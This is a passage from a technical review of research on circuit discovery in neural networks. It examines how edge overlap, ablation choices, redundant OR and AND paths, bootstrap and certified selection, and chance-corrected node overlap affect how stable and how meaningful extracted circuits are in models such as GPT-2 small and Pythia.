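These circuits are so small that each overlap depends on a few edges. The 0.071 on IOI means that a nine-edge circuit and a six-edge circuit share one edge. The 0.086 on Greater-Than means that a ten-edge circuit shares three edges with a 28-edge one, and the difference in size alone limits that overlap to at most 0.36. The 0.571 comes from a 16-edge circuit that lies entirely inside the 28-edge one, so the two differ only in how many edges they include.

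The error hardly changes when the edges do. On IOI, this is probably because the different circuits explain the behaviour equally badly. An error of 0.69 means that the circuit disagrees with the model on over two thirds of prompts, and circuits of 3 and 12 edges both have this error. In the base Llama model, circuits of 7, 117 and 448 edges had errors of 0.65, 0.64 and 0.59. These errors are probably close to the error from ablating nearly everything. Low overlap between such circuits shows that the extraction is arbitrary at this size. Showing that the model has several good circuits would require finding several circuits with low error.

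The settings matter less in some cases. On IOI in GPT-2 small, three of the EAP-IG variants returned the same 20-edge circuit, even though they differed in whether they summed scores or took the median, and in whether they ablated with a mean or with another prompt. Plain EAP found 12 edges on the same task, nine of which were also in the 20-edge circuit.

When Méloux and colleagues varied the data, the estimator and the threshold together on Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, the 330 resulting circuits used only 464 (1.4%) of the 32,491 possible edges. Half of the 464 appeared in fewer than 10% of the circuits, and only a handful in more than 80%. The circuits therefore came from a small part of the graph but differed in which of its edges they included. Seven of the ten most common edges run from one MLP block to another or to the logits. Since circuits for different tasks tend to share their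 MLP layers, the most stable edges may be among the least specific to the task.

### When a new ablation asks a new question

Two of the IOI circuits in the table contain the same six edges, but their errors are 0.69 and 0.82, so the difference must come from the ablation.

Miller and colleagues (2024) reported this kind of dependence early on, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. The hand-made IOI circuit kept 87% of the logit difference when Wang and colleagues ablated the heads outside it. Miller and colleagues instead ablated every edge missing from the published diagram, and the average rose to nearly 150%. Ablating heads leaves all connections between the circuit's own heads in place, including those the diagram omits, so Wang and colleagues tested a larger circuit than they had drawn. The score also rose with the number of prompts averaged to compute the replacement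 activations, and averaging about four prompts reproduced the 87%.

They argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation destroys the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the components that make the model output a name at all. Replacing activations with their mean over IOI prompts preserves that information, so the circuit only has to determine which name to output.

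Miller and colleagues' best evidence comes from two tiny transformers, each compiled from a known program. Conmy and colleagues had compared three extraction methods on these models, with fairly weak results. But the reference circuits assumed zero ablation, while the methods replaced activations with values from other inputs, and two of the methods ablated nodes although the reference listed edges. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation and the same units for the methods and the reference, all three methods recovered the reference exactly. At least in these toy cases, the earlier results were weak because the methods and the reference defined the circuit differently, not because extraction was unreliable.

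The same issue arises in an experiment by Méloux and colleagues, who corrupted GPT-2 small's prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings, at amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the amplitude, and the overlap between them was most erratic near 0.2. Weak noise leaves most of the prompt's information intact and tests the response to small disturbances, whereas strong noise destroys it, so the circuits found with weak and strong noise could differ and both be correct. Results across a range of amplitudes are still worth reporting, because an edge that appears at every amplitude supports a broader claim than one that appears only near 0.2.

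### Two paths where one would do

Some disagreements would remain even with unlimited data and one agreed ablation. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, trace them to the way a component combines its inputs. In their toy model, two attention heads feed one unit, and each head contributes 1 when intact and 0 when ablated. With $x$ as the sum, the unit computes one of two functions:

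$$\text{OR}(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x), \qquad \text{AND}(x) = \max(0,\, x - 1).$$

The OR gate outputs 1 if either path is intact. With both intact, $x = 2$. Ablating either path alone lowers the sum to 1 but leaves the output at 1, so each path scores zero. In the corrupted run, $x = 0$, and restoring either path alone raises the output from 0 to 1, so each path looks sufficient for the whole behaviour.

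Greedy pruning, which ACDC uses, gives a third result. It ablates the first path and, because the output doesn't change, removes that path permanently. Ablating the second path then lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the program keeps it. The circuit therefore contains whichever path the program tests last.

An AND gate reverses the pattern, because it needs both paths. Ablating either path drops the output from 1 to 0, and restoring only one leaves it at 0.

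| Method | OR gate: scores of the two paths | AND gate: scores of the two paths |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating one at a time | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Restoring one at a time | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| EAP | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| EAP-IG with many steps | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Greedy pruning by ablation | keeps the last one tested | keeps both |

EAP misses the OR gate because the function is flat at $x = 2$. If blending the prompts strengthens both paths together, the slope for either gate is 1 over half of the blend and 0 over the other half, which gives the EAP-IG values. EAP-IG finds all four edges but can't tell the gate that needs both paths from the gate that needs only one.

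Chen and colleagues found both patterns in GPT-2 small on IOI. They measured how much a pair of edges into the same node changes the output, in KL divergence. One OR pair had an effect of 0.28 with both edges intact, 0.27 with either one alone and zero with neither. An AND pair had an effect of 0.50 with both edges, but only 0.02 or 0.04 with one. A third type, called an ADDER, had an effect of 0.65 with both and about half that with one. Edges into an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same function, as expected of backups, while AND gates joined heads with different functions.

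Chen and colleagues extract one circuit by ablating and another by restoring. They call an edge AND if it appears only in the first, OR if only in the second, and ADDER if in both. If the first circuit is allowed more edges than the second, some ADDER edges will be mislabelled as AND, so the labels depend on the cut-off. The labels also depend on the method, since ACDC yields nearly equal numbers of the three types, while learned masks yield mostly ADDER edges.

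If redundant paths cause disagreement between runs, combining ablation with restoration should make circuits more consistent across runs. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. For 1,000-edge IOI circuits, the combination lowered that count by about 22 edges for ACDC, 90 for learned masks and 5 for EAP. The improvement is modest, since two such circuits with nothing in common would differ on 2,000 edges.

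EAP had little to gain because it leaves out OR edges every time, which makes its circuits consistent but incomplete. ACDC's circuits can also be both if everyone runs the same code and tests edges in the same order. Every run then keeps the same one of two equivalent paths, so laboratories can agree perfectly while all missing the other. The usual test of faithfulness won't reveal the omission either. To detect it, one has to remove the circuit and see whether the rest of the model can still do the task.

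### Selecting edges by bootstrap

The repairs proposed so far mostly address the data. The simplest one drops edges whose scores are inconsistent. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples of the same task. In GPT-2 small on IOI, 9.1% of edges with non-negligible scores helped the task in some samples and hurt it in others. For Qwen-2.5, a small model from Alibaba, the share was 6.5% on multiple-choice questions. Their filter resamples the data $\tau = 10$ times, takes the mean $\mu_e$ and standard deviation $\sigma_e$ of each edge's scores, and keeps the edge if the whole interval

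$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}}$$

lies on one side of a threshold.

This filter is weaker than a 95% confidence interval should be. The standard deviation across bootstrap resamples already estimates the uncertainty of the score. Dividing it by $\sqrt{10}$ makes the interval about a third as wide, and using more resamples would shrink it towards zero. An edge with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 has an interval from 0.38 to 1.62, so it passes a threshold of zero, even though about one resample in six would give it a negative score if the scores follow a normal distribution.

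Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the filter improves faithfulness, but not whether it makes circuits from different samples overlap more. The effect on faithfulness depends on the measure. One measure rises with the circuit's task performance, even beyond the full model's. On validation data for IOI, the filter raised it from 2.93 to 3.19 in GPT-2 small, and also raised it in Qwen-2.5 and Google's Gemma-2. The second measure is the distance between the circuit's performance and the full model's, where lower is better. It improved only in Gemma-2, and rose from 0.041 to 0.097 in GPT-2 small and from 0.025 to 0.285 in Qwen-2.5. In those two models, filtering made the circuit better at the task but moved its performance further from the full model's. The filter presumably removed some edges that the model uses but whose effects vary from prompt to prompt.

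### Certified circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee. Their method deletes each example from the dataset with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, runs any extraction method on what is left, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, with a statistical margin for the limited number of runs. If it is absent from more than $\tau$ of them, the method certifies it as out. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the component out of the circuit. The decisions hold for every dataset within

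$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example.

For the vision models, $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, which gives $r = 1$. An edited image survives deletion in only 40% of runs, so one edit can lower a component's share by at most 0.4, from 0.95 to 0.55. That is still a majority, but it is far below the 0.95 needed for certification. The proof therefore establishes only that the majority vote is unchanged, which is weaker than the unchanged decision claimed in the theorem. If someone repeated the whole procedure on the edited dataset, the method might abstain and the component would drop out of the circuit.

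The certified radius can be much larger for language models, up to 59 edits on Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, but this requires a deletion rate of 0.99. With 100 prompts in the dataset, each run then uses one prompt on average, and over a third of the runs get none. An edge that survives this deletion is certainly not a product of a few unusual prompts, but it has to appear in circuits extracted from almost no data.

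Anani and colleagues report very high agreement between runs. They repeated the certification for ResNet-101, an image classifier, with 40 random seeds on each of 100 classes. The mean overlap was 0.973, and it stayed above 0.95 even for the ten least stable classes. These circuits consist of channels, which are nodes, and the seeds changed only the random deletions from the same 50 images per class. With 1,000 deletions per run, a component's estimated share has a standard error of about 0.007 when it is near 0.95, so only components very close to the threshold can cross it between runs. In a harder test, they extracted the circuits again from other image collections, such as objects in unusual settings. Certified circuits generally overlapped more than ordinary ones there too, which is better evidence of stability than agreement between seeds.

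It is doubtful that the certified circuits are also more correct. On ImageNet-A, photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, the full ResNet-101 was right 7% of the time and its certified circuits 94%. Anani and colleagues take this as a sign that the circuits capture the concept and leave out misleading cues. But they test each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit for "crocodile" that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. The circuits also describe the model's behavior on these images poorly, because they succeed where the model nearly always fails.

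On IOI in GPT-2 small, certified circuits matched the full model's perfect accuracy with 12.9% of the edges, compared with 30% for ordinary EAP-IG. The certified circuits still had about 4,200 edges.

Certification also inherits any systematic error in the extraction method. Suppose greedy pruning always tests two redundant paths in the same order and keeps the second in all 1,000 runs. The procedure then certifies the second path as in the circuit and the equivalent first path as out, and changing the data would not reveal the mistake. The guarantee covers changes to the examples, but not to the estimator, ablation or target size.

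### Inclusion frequencies

Researchers can report how often each edge appears instead of forcing a decision on whether to include it. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues did this for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, in *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026). They adapted ACDC to find the edges a model needs to recognise a class, using copies of each photograph with the object painted out as corrupted inputs. For each of ten classes, they extracted 20 circuits, each from a different sample of 128 images.

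About a third of the edges (34.5%) appeared in at least 90% of the runs for their class. Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable. Two circuits for the same class typically had an overlap of 0.6 to 0.8, but a single overlap score may not reveal a stable core of edges. For example, if a third of the edges appeared in every run and each of the others appeared independently in half of the runs, the average overlap would be about 0.6.

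Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy in the model, with several overlapping subgraphs that can do the same job. Some of it must be sampling noise, since the overlap between circuits rose steadily as they increased the sample from 8 images to 128. If the order of testing is fixed, exact redundancy would not produce variation, because greedy pruning would keep the same path each time. The paths must instead be nearly equal in value, so that the sample can change which one is kept.

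Unlike the other two repairs, this one has some evidence that its circuits distinguish between classes. Circuits for the same class overlapped more than circuits for different classes, and the edges present in all 20 runs differed between classes. Related classes had more similar circuits. For example, two breeds of corgi shared more edges with each other than with revolvers. The pruning threshold may explain part of this pattern. Żukowska and colleagues set a separate threshold for each class, from about 0.0005 to 0.001 in the OpenCLIP model, and nearly all the dog breeds had the same low value. Equal thresholds tend to give circuits of similar size, which raises the Jaccard overlap.

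A stable core also may not work as a circuit. If two paths are redundant and which one survives depends on the sample, each path appears in about half of the runs and the core contains neither. Running the core alone would then break the behaviour, even though each of the 20 circuits preserves it.

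## Do circuits with different edges compute different things?

Żukowska and colleagues' circuits for one image class differ in many of their edges, although each preserves the behaviour. The network may have several mechanisms for the task, and each extraction finds one of them. Or it may have a single mechanism with more connections than a sparse circuit needs, so each extraction keeps a different subset. Edge overlap would be low in either case, so we can't tell which is true by comparing edge lists alone.

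In 2024, researchers often judged a new extraction method by how much its circuits overlapped with a known circuit. Hanna and colleagues found that year that EAP and EAP-IG circuits in GPT-2 small both had high node overlap with reference circuits, but the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful. They concluded that overlap is "no substitute" for faithfulness. A circuit works through whole paths from input to output. If a node loses its last incoming edge, it receives only corrupted activity, as if it weren't in the circuit, so one missing edge can disable many that are present.

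Makou and colleagues report that circuits with different edges sometimes perform differently and sometimes perform alike. They tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on copying a token from earlier in the prompt. In the 160-million-parameter model, ACDC circuits were right on 92% of prompts and EAP-IG circuits of the same size on only 15%, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.42 between them. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, ACDC circuits from different kinds of prompt overlapped even less (0.37), but they were right on 86% of each other's prompts, compared with 88% of their own.

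### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to test every subgraph. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each of its subgraphs with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 computed XOR perfectly.

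They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each of the 85 circuits as logic gates. For example, a neuron's activity might be 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are 1. A threshold between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, and a threshold between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. The search kept both labels unless one of them left a later neuron without a consistent reading. The circuits had an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 in total.

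They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that respond to interchange interventions exactly as the algorithm predicts. They tried two algorithms on the XOR network and found perfect matches for both, 159 in all. XOR has only four input combinations, so a shortage of data can't explain these numbers. This non-identifiability got worse as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for circuit readings and from 8 to 3,700 for algorithm matches, and no network had exactly one circuit reading.

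The count of 85 circuits overstates the disagreement, because adding a harmless edge to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit whose mechanism barely differs. The many interpretations of each circuit are more troubling, because two researchers with identical edge lists could still defend different algorithms.

Networks may have many explanations partly because they have spare capacity. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. But large networks can also have many explanations. In a classifier of handwritten digits, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, and any working circuit for the earlier layers could be joined to each of them.

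### Two IOI circuits that share 4% of their edges

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for such alternatives deliberately in GPT-2 small. (They are a different group from the Chen, Zhu and colleagues who studied logic gates.) Like Bhaskar and colleagues' Edge Pruning, their method learns a mask over the edges. For each edge $e$, the search adjusts a number $\ell_e$, and $\sigma(\ell_e)$ is the mask value between 0 and 1. After one run has returned a subgraph $R$, the next run minimises

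$$L = L_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{sparsity}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_o\,\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(\ell_e).$$

The first two terms favour correct answers and few edges. The third favours subgraphs whose complement (all the other edges) fails at the task. The last term is the overlap penalty, which discourages reusing edges of $R$. Edges outside the subgraph pass on a value of zero.

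On IOI, the method found two subgraphs, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both with 100% accuracy. They share 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Random subgraphs of these sizes would share about 46, or 1.9%. Two runs without the penalty overlapped by 18.5%. On eight other tasks or task groups, pairs found with the penalty overlapped by 5% to 11%. Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the same task are active when the model runs normally, unlike the Backup Name Mover Heads, which take over only after damage.

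Their own further results make me doubt this. They repeated the IOI search 20 times and obtained subgraphs averaging 929 edges, with 11 edges common to all 20. Twenty random subgraphs of this size would have no edges in common, and those 11 edges alone reach over 90% accuracy. The other 900 or so edges in each subgraph therefore add less than ten points.

Within the 11 edges, they found a chain of three that scores 86.7% alone. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 10.7, then to the output. Wang and colleagues classed head 10.7 as a Negative Name Mover, a head that makes the correct name less likely in the intact model. In the three-edge subgraph, nothing reaches the head's query or key, so it presumably attends equally to every position. "John" occurs twice in the running example and "Mary" once, so a head that lowers the logit of each name it attends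 to would lower "John" more, leaving "Mary" ahead. If that is the explanation, the subgraph gets the right answer by using the head in a way the intact model does not.

Chen and colleagues stress that the model can do without any one of the three edges. Deleting one from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more, but deleting any two reduces it to about 31%. This is odd because the edges form a chain, which one deletion already breaks, so the second deletion must lower accuracy through other routes. When they excluded all three edges, their search found no subgraph with more than 80% accuracy on the full task. The search succeeded when they restricted the prompts to one order of names. But the answer is then always the first name, or always the second, so a subgraph can succeed without detecting which name repeats.

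The results for the complements are also hard to reconcile with two independent mechanisms. Without the first subgraph's edges, the rest of the model scores 46%, about chance for a choice between two names, even though it still contains 1,193 of the second subgraph's 1,289 edges. Either the second subgraph needs the 96 missing edges, or it works only when the model's other edges are turned off. The completeness term contributes to this result because it favors a first subgraph that includes edges the rest of the model needs.

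A mask found under zero ablation therefore shows what some of the trained weights can do after a search has zeroed about 97% of the connections, but it does not by itself show what the intact model does. Zeros can lie outside the range of activity the components normally receive, which is one reason Hanna and colleagues use activity from corrupted prompts instead. Chen and colleagues' experiments with two older methods show how much the criterion matters. Between runs, they changed only the order in which ACDC tested heads within a layer, and for Edge Pruning they changed the random seed.

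| Method on IOI | Replacement activity | Criterion | Mean edges | Edges in every run | Share of mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | zero | full output distribution | 2,195 | 302 | 14% |
| ACDC | another prompt | full output distribution | 353 | 174 | 49% |
| Edge Pruning | another prompt | correct answer | 320 | 35 | 11% |
| Edge Pruning | another prompt | full output distribution | 499 | 226 | 45% |

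The runs agree much more when the circuit has to match the whole output distribution, or when ablated edges carry realistic activity. Matching the distribution may bring in edges unrelated to the task, as Chen and colleagues suggest, but those edges still help produce the model's predictions on these prompts. A useful control would run the same mask search on GPT-2 small with shuffled weights. If it found an accurate IOI subgraph there too, the search would be creating a circuit that performs the task rather than finding one the trained model already uses.

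They also give a theoretical argument from superposition, in which many components' contributions add up in a shared space. If edges affect the logits additively, a subgraph's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. Suppose there are $E$ edges, subgraphs use $s$ of them, contributions are at most $B$, and $D$ is the number of logits over all prompts. Two different subgraphs must then agree to within $\delta$ on every logit if

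$$\binom{E}{s} > \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta}\right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}.$$

There are more subgraphs than distinguishable sums, so some subgraphs must agree. With still more subgraphs, some agreeing pair must also have low overlap. But this condition is hard to meet. The proof's simplified graph has 156 edges for GPT-2 small, and even with only ten distinguishable values per logit and two logits per prompt, the guarantee holds for at most 22 prompts. The proof also shows only that the two subgraphs agree with each other. The theorem assumes that they agree with the full model, so both could be wrong. The argument makes alternative circuits plausible, but the evidence for them has to come from experiments.

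### Circuits for rare and common words

Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were. Their prompts have the form "A B C D … A B C", and the correct continuation is "D". Four conditions each used words from one of four frequency bands, based on Pythia's training text, and a fifth control condition mixed the bands. The bands had matching word lengths, and all words were in lower case. They ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

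The edge lists suggest specialisation. In all five models, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. The gaps were small (0.013 to 0.032), but their confidence intervals excluded zero. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also consistently larger.

To test whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues took the edges found in all five conditions and added the edges found only in band $b$. They measured the gain in accuracy on that band, $\Delta_b$, and on each other condition $b'$, $\Delta_{b\to b'}$. The ratio

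$$\text{TE}(b) = \frac{\text{mean}_{b' \neq b}\,\Delta_{b \to b'}}{\Delta_b}$$

is 1 if the added edges help everywhere equally, and near 0 if they help only their own band. It ranged from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest. In Pythia-1.4B, edges "specific" to one band raised accuracy by 76 points on that band and by 73 points on the others, while equally many random edges added one point. Only 1% to 2% of the band-specific edges recurred in all three extractions. By a separate EAP-IG ranking, most of them were also too unimportant to make the cut. They look like a changing selection from a pool of useful but replaceable connections.

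The edges common to all five conditions do not reproduce the full circuit's accuracy on their own. In Pythia-1.4B they recovered 14% of it. Adding the edges found in three or four of the conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. This would be expected if there were several near-equivalent paths, each missing from some circuits. Ablating a circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the others, so no second mechanism took over.

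Interchange interventions supported the same conclusion. Makou and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in another band. At the best layer, the output followed the second prompt at least 94% of the time in models above 70 million parameters, and swaps across bands worked as well as swaps within one. But the best layer was usually late (layer 11 of 12 in Pythia-160M, for example), when the stream may already hold the answer. The swap shows that the bands store the answer in the same format, but they could still compute it differently.

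The small transformers with two known rules are a check on whether the pipeline can detect a difference where one exists. In those six models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and circuits for different rules by 0.21. The transfer ratio across rules was −0.06, so edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The pipeline can therefore detect two routes that barely share components, but this doesn't show that it would detect a partial division of labour in an ordinary language model.

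Small differences between the bands remain possible because the transfer test had 80% power only for advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The test found an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points for a band's own edges. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the ablation method because the advantage vanished under zero ablation, but the three larger models barely worked under zero ablation. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was larger, about five to seven points, though not statistically significant. I would not count that as evidence that the advantage had disappeared. ACDC also keeps or removes an edge for all token positions at once, so the test can't detect two bands using the same edge at different positions.

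Whole circuits transferred less evenly than one would expect from the ratios. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words scored 92% on common words, but circuits for common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the circuits for common words. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement supports this explanation, because its circuits for rarer words were not systematically larger and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. The band-specific edges again transferred well, with ratios from 0.94 to 0.99.

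Results like these depend on ablating individual edges. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of any node that has at least one edge in the circuit. When Makou and colleagues evaluated the common edges that way, accuracy rose by 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a transfer test that kept all of these connections, almost any circuit would work on almost any condition.

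### Circuits that fail on other inputs

Other changes to the prompts do produce circuits that fail to transfer. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made 32 variants of four tasks, such as IOI with three people instead of two. They extracted a circuit for each variant with EAP-IG and tested it on related variants. Of 136 pairs across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither.

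All nine pairs for sequence completion transferred both ways, but only 3 of 21 for IOI did. Sequence completion is essentially the copying task that Makou and colleagues used, so the contrast between the two studies may come largely from the choice of task. Edge overlap predicted the outcome poorly. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. All three medians are higher than the 0.37 at which Pythia-1.4B's circuits still transferred.

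The clearest decline was in entity binding, where the model is given a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must output the contents of one box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Rai and colleagues estimated noise by resampling the test prompts, which leaves out variation from repeating the extraction, but that variation probably can't explain a drop of 0.66. The drop still doesn't prove that the model uses two algorithms, because the same lookup could run through different heads for early and late positions.

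A single circuit can also combine several mechanisms and still have high faithfulness on a varied dataset. Rai and colleagues mixed addition and entity-binding prompts in equal numbers and extracted one circuit from Llama-3.1-8B. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as that of the circuits extracted for each task alone. Those single-task circuits scored only 0.12 and −0.17 on each other's task. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 15% were shared only with the addition circuit, 55% only with the entity-binding circuit and 28% with both. To separate such mechanisms, they group prompts by their edge scores before extracting a circuit for each group, and they treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

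Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, treats this kind of variation as information about the model. He divided addition problems for Gemma-2-2B into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand, scored every edge on each type, and compared the edge rankings across types. At a rank correlation threshold of 0.6, the types formed about five families. Problems with a longer first number and problems with a longer second number fell into different families, although the order doesn't affect the sum. Accuracy sometimes differed by more than 20 points between the two orders. Sun infers that the model has not learned one general procedure for addition.

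The number of families depends on the threshold, and at 0.4 there is only one. As Makou and colleagues point out, Sun did not test whether the structural differences change what the circuits do. But his edge scores vary with the model's accuracy, so the differences in structure could help explain the differences in accuracy. In the copying task, the four larger Pythia models were at least 92.9% accurate in every band, so a large difference in mechanism would have been more surprising.

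Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, shows how circuits can look like alternatives without being separate mechanisms. He asked three small models questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). He then set 12 MLP neurons to the activity they have when the question is only who the main character is. In most cases the model then gave the answer to that simpler question, here "Simba". Doing the same with 12 random neurons never had this effect. He tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

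The neurons' effects mostly added up, which may be enough to explain these pairs. Suppose each of 12 neurons reduces the model's preference for the right answer by 1 logit. If the preference starts at 3.5, any four neurons will reverse it, and the group contains three separate sets of four. If it starts at 6.5, seven neurons are needed, and any two sets of seven overlap. In Yavuz's data, the number of "mechanisms" did depend partly on how confident the model was. He found separate subsets in 13 of 15 cases with a preference below 4 logits, but in only 4 of 13 above it, though he chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data.

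He also found a group of neurons that passed a transfer test because the model needed their nearly constant signal. In a smaller model answering questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the preference for the right answer by 27%, and by 24% on new questions. Replacing their activity with its value from other questions had almost no effect, because it barely varied between questions, and it carried no detectable information about any particular capital. Both studies are pilots, with up to 11 questions per model in the *Lion King* study and 20 in this one, but the problem with constant neurons could affect any transfer test that uses zero ablation.

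### Telling the readings apart

Transfer alone can't distinguish one mechanism sampled twice from two mechanisms that both run on every input, because in both cases each circuit would work on all the prompts. Telling them apart requires ablating one circuit while leaving the rest of the model running, as with the redundant paths of an OR gate.

| What the model has | Run each circuit on the other's prompts | Ablate circuit A only | Ablate both circuits |
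|---|---|---|---|
| One mechanism, sampled twice | works | behaviour fails | behaviour fails |
| Two parallel mechanisms for all prompts | works | behaviour survives | behaviour fails |
| Different mechanisms for different prompts | fails | fails only on A's prompts | fails on both |

The copying circuits fit the first row, as far as Makou and colleagues tested them. Their small transformers with two rules fit the third. GPT-2 small's Name Movers and their backups come closest to the second. Chen and colleagues' two IOI subgraphs would need to fit the second row to support their conclusion, but ablating the first subgraph reduced the model to chance performance.

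Before using the table, a researcher needs several extractions from the same prompts, because a difference between conditions means little if repeated runs differ as much. The circuits should also be of similar size, and the ablated edges should carry realistic activity. Even then, if the behaviour survives the ablation, the second mechanism may have been running all along or may have started only afterward. Telling which requires measuring that mechanism's contribution in the intact model.

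## Are heads, layers and other nodes steadier than edges?

The two IOI subgraphs that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small share only 4.1% of their edges but 64.2% of their nodes. On their other eight tasks or task groups, node overlap ranged from 49% to 93%. They conclude that the subgraphs differ mainly in how information flows between components, and less in which components appear. But each IOI subgraph contains about 70% of all nodes in the graph, and any two sets that large will share many nodes.

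### Correcting the node overlap for chance

Suppose two random subgraphs contain shares $a$ and $b$ of all nodes. On average, a share $ab$ of the nodes will be in both, so

$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{ab}{a+b-ab}.$$

The IOI subgraphs contain 67.7% and 73.0% of the nodes, which gives

$$\frac{0.677 \times 0.730}{0.677 + 0.730 - 0.494} = 0.54.$$

The expected overlap by chance is therefore 54%, compared with the 64% observed. The two subgraphs share 55.0% of the graph's nodes. They would share 49.4% by chance and can share at most 67.7%, the size of the smaller subgraph. The corrected score is the observed value's position between chance and the maximum, which is 0.31. Like Kuncheva's index, this score is 0 at the chance level, and it reaches 1 when the smaller subgraph lies inside the larger.

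The table repeats the calculation for all nine pairs. The densities and observed overlaps come from Chen and colleagues. The chance levels and corrected scores are new calculations from those figures.

| Task | Node densities | Node overlap | By chance | Corrected score | Edge overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 67.7%, 73.0% | 64.2% | 54% | 0.31 | 4.1% |
| BLiMP (mixed grammar tasks) | 76.7%, 77.1% | 66.9% | 62% | 0.14 | 5.1% |
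| Anaphor gender agreement | 62.8%, 76.0% | 62.1% | 52% | 0.36 | 6.2% |
| Anaphor number agreement | 66.4%, 74.7% | 61.4% | 54% | 0.24 | 5.3% |
| Determiner–noun agreement | 57.9%, 54.2% | 55.3% | 39% | 0.37 | 5.8% |
| Same, irregular nouns | 51.1%, 60.4% | 49.0% | 38% | 0.29 | 6.2% |
| Same, with an adjective | 71.5%, 66.7% | 67.2% | 53% | 0.41 | 7.5% |
| Same, irregular, with an adjective | 76.2%, 64.8% | 71.8% | 54% | 0.62 | 6.4% |
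| Python docstrings | 89.0%, 88.0% | 93.0% | 79% | 0.72 | 11.0% |

Most of the raw node overlap is what we would expect by chance from sets of this size. Correcting for chance also changes how the tasks rank. The mixed grammar tasks have one of the higher raw overlaps but the lowest corrected score.

On the same scale, the edges of the IOI pair score only 0.05, compared with 0.31 for its nodes. The comparison is unfair to edges because the search penalised shared edges but not shared nodes. Two IOI runs without the penalty had an edge overlap of 18.5%. If each subgraph had 987 edges, the average for such runs, their corrected edge score is about 0.29, close to the penalised pair's node score. The nodes of the unpenalised runs may agree better than that, but Chen and colleagues give no node figures for them.

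Other evidence suggests that components can stay while connections change. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the known IOI circuit in GPT-2 small on new prompt formats, including some that mention the answer name more than once. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) summarizes the result as reuse of the circuit with additional input edges, and warns against assuming either reuse or failure in other settings.

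### Early layers or late layers?

Statements about layers are coarser still. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested whether they survive a change of settings, again on IOI in GPT-2 small. The test was motivated by the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that includes the system's general logic. Circuits are an obvious source for this documentation, but it is weak evidence if a second competent analyst, using the same model and tool, would file something incompatible.

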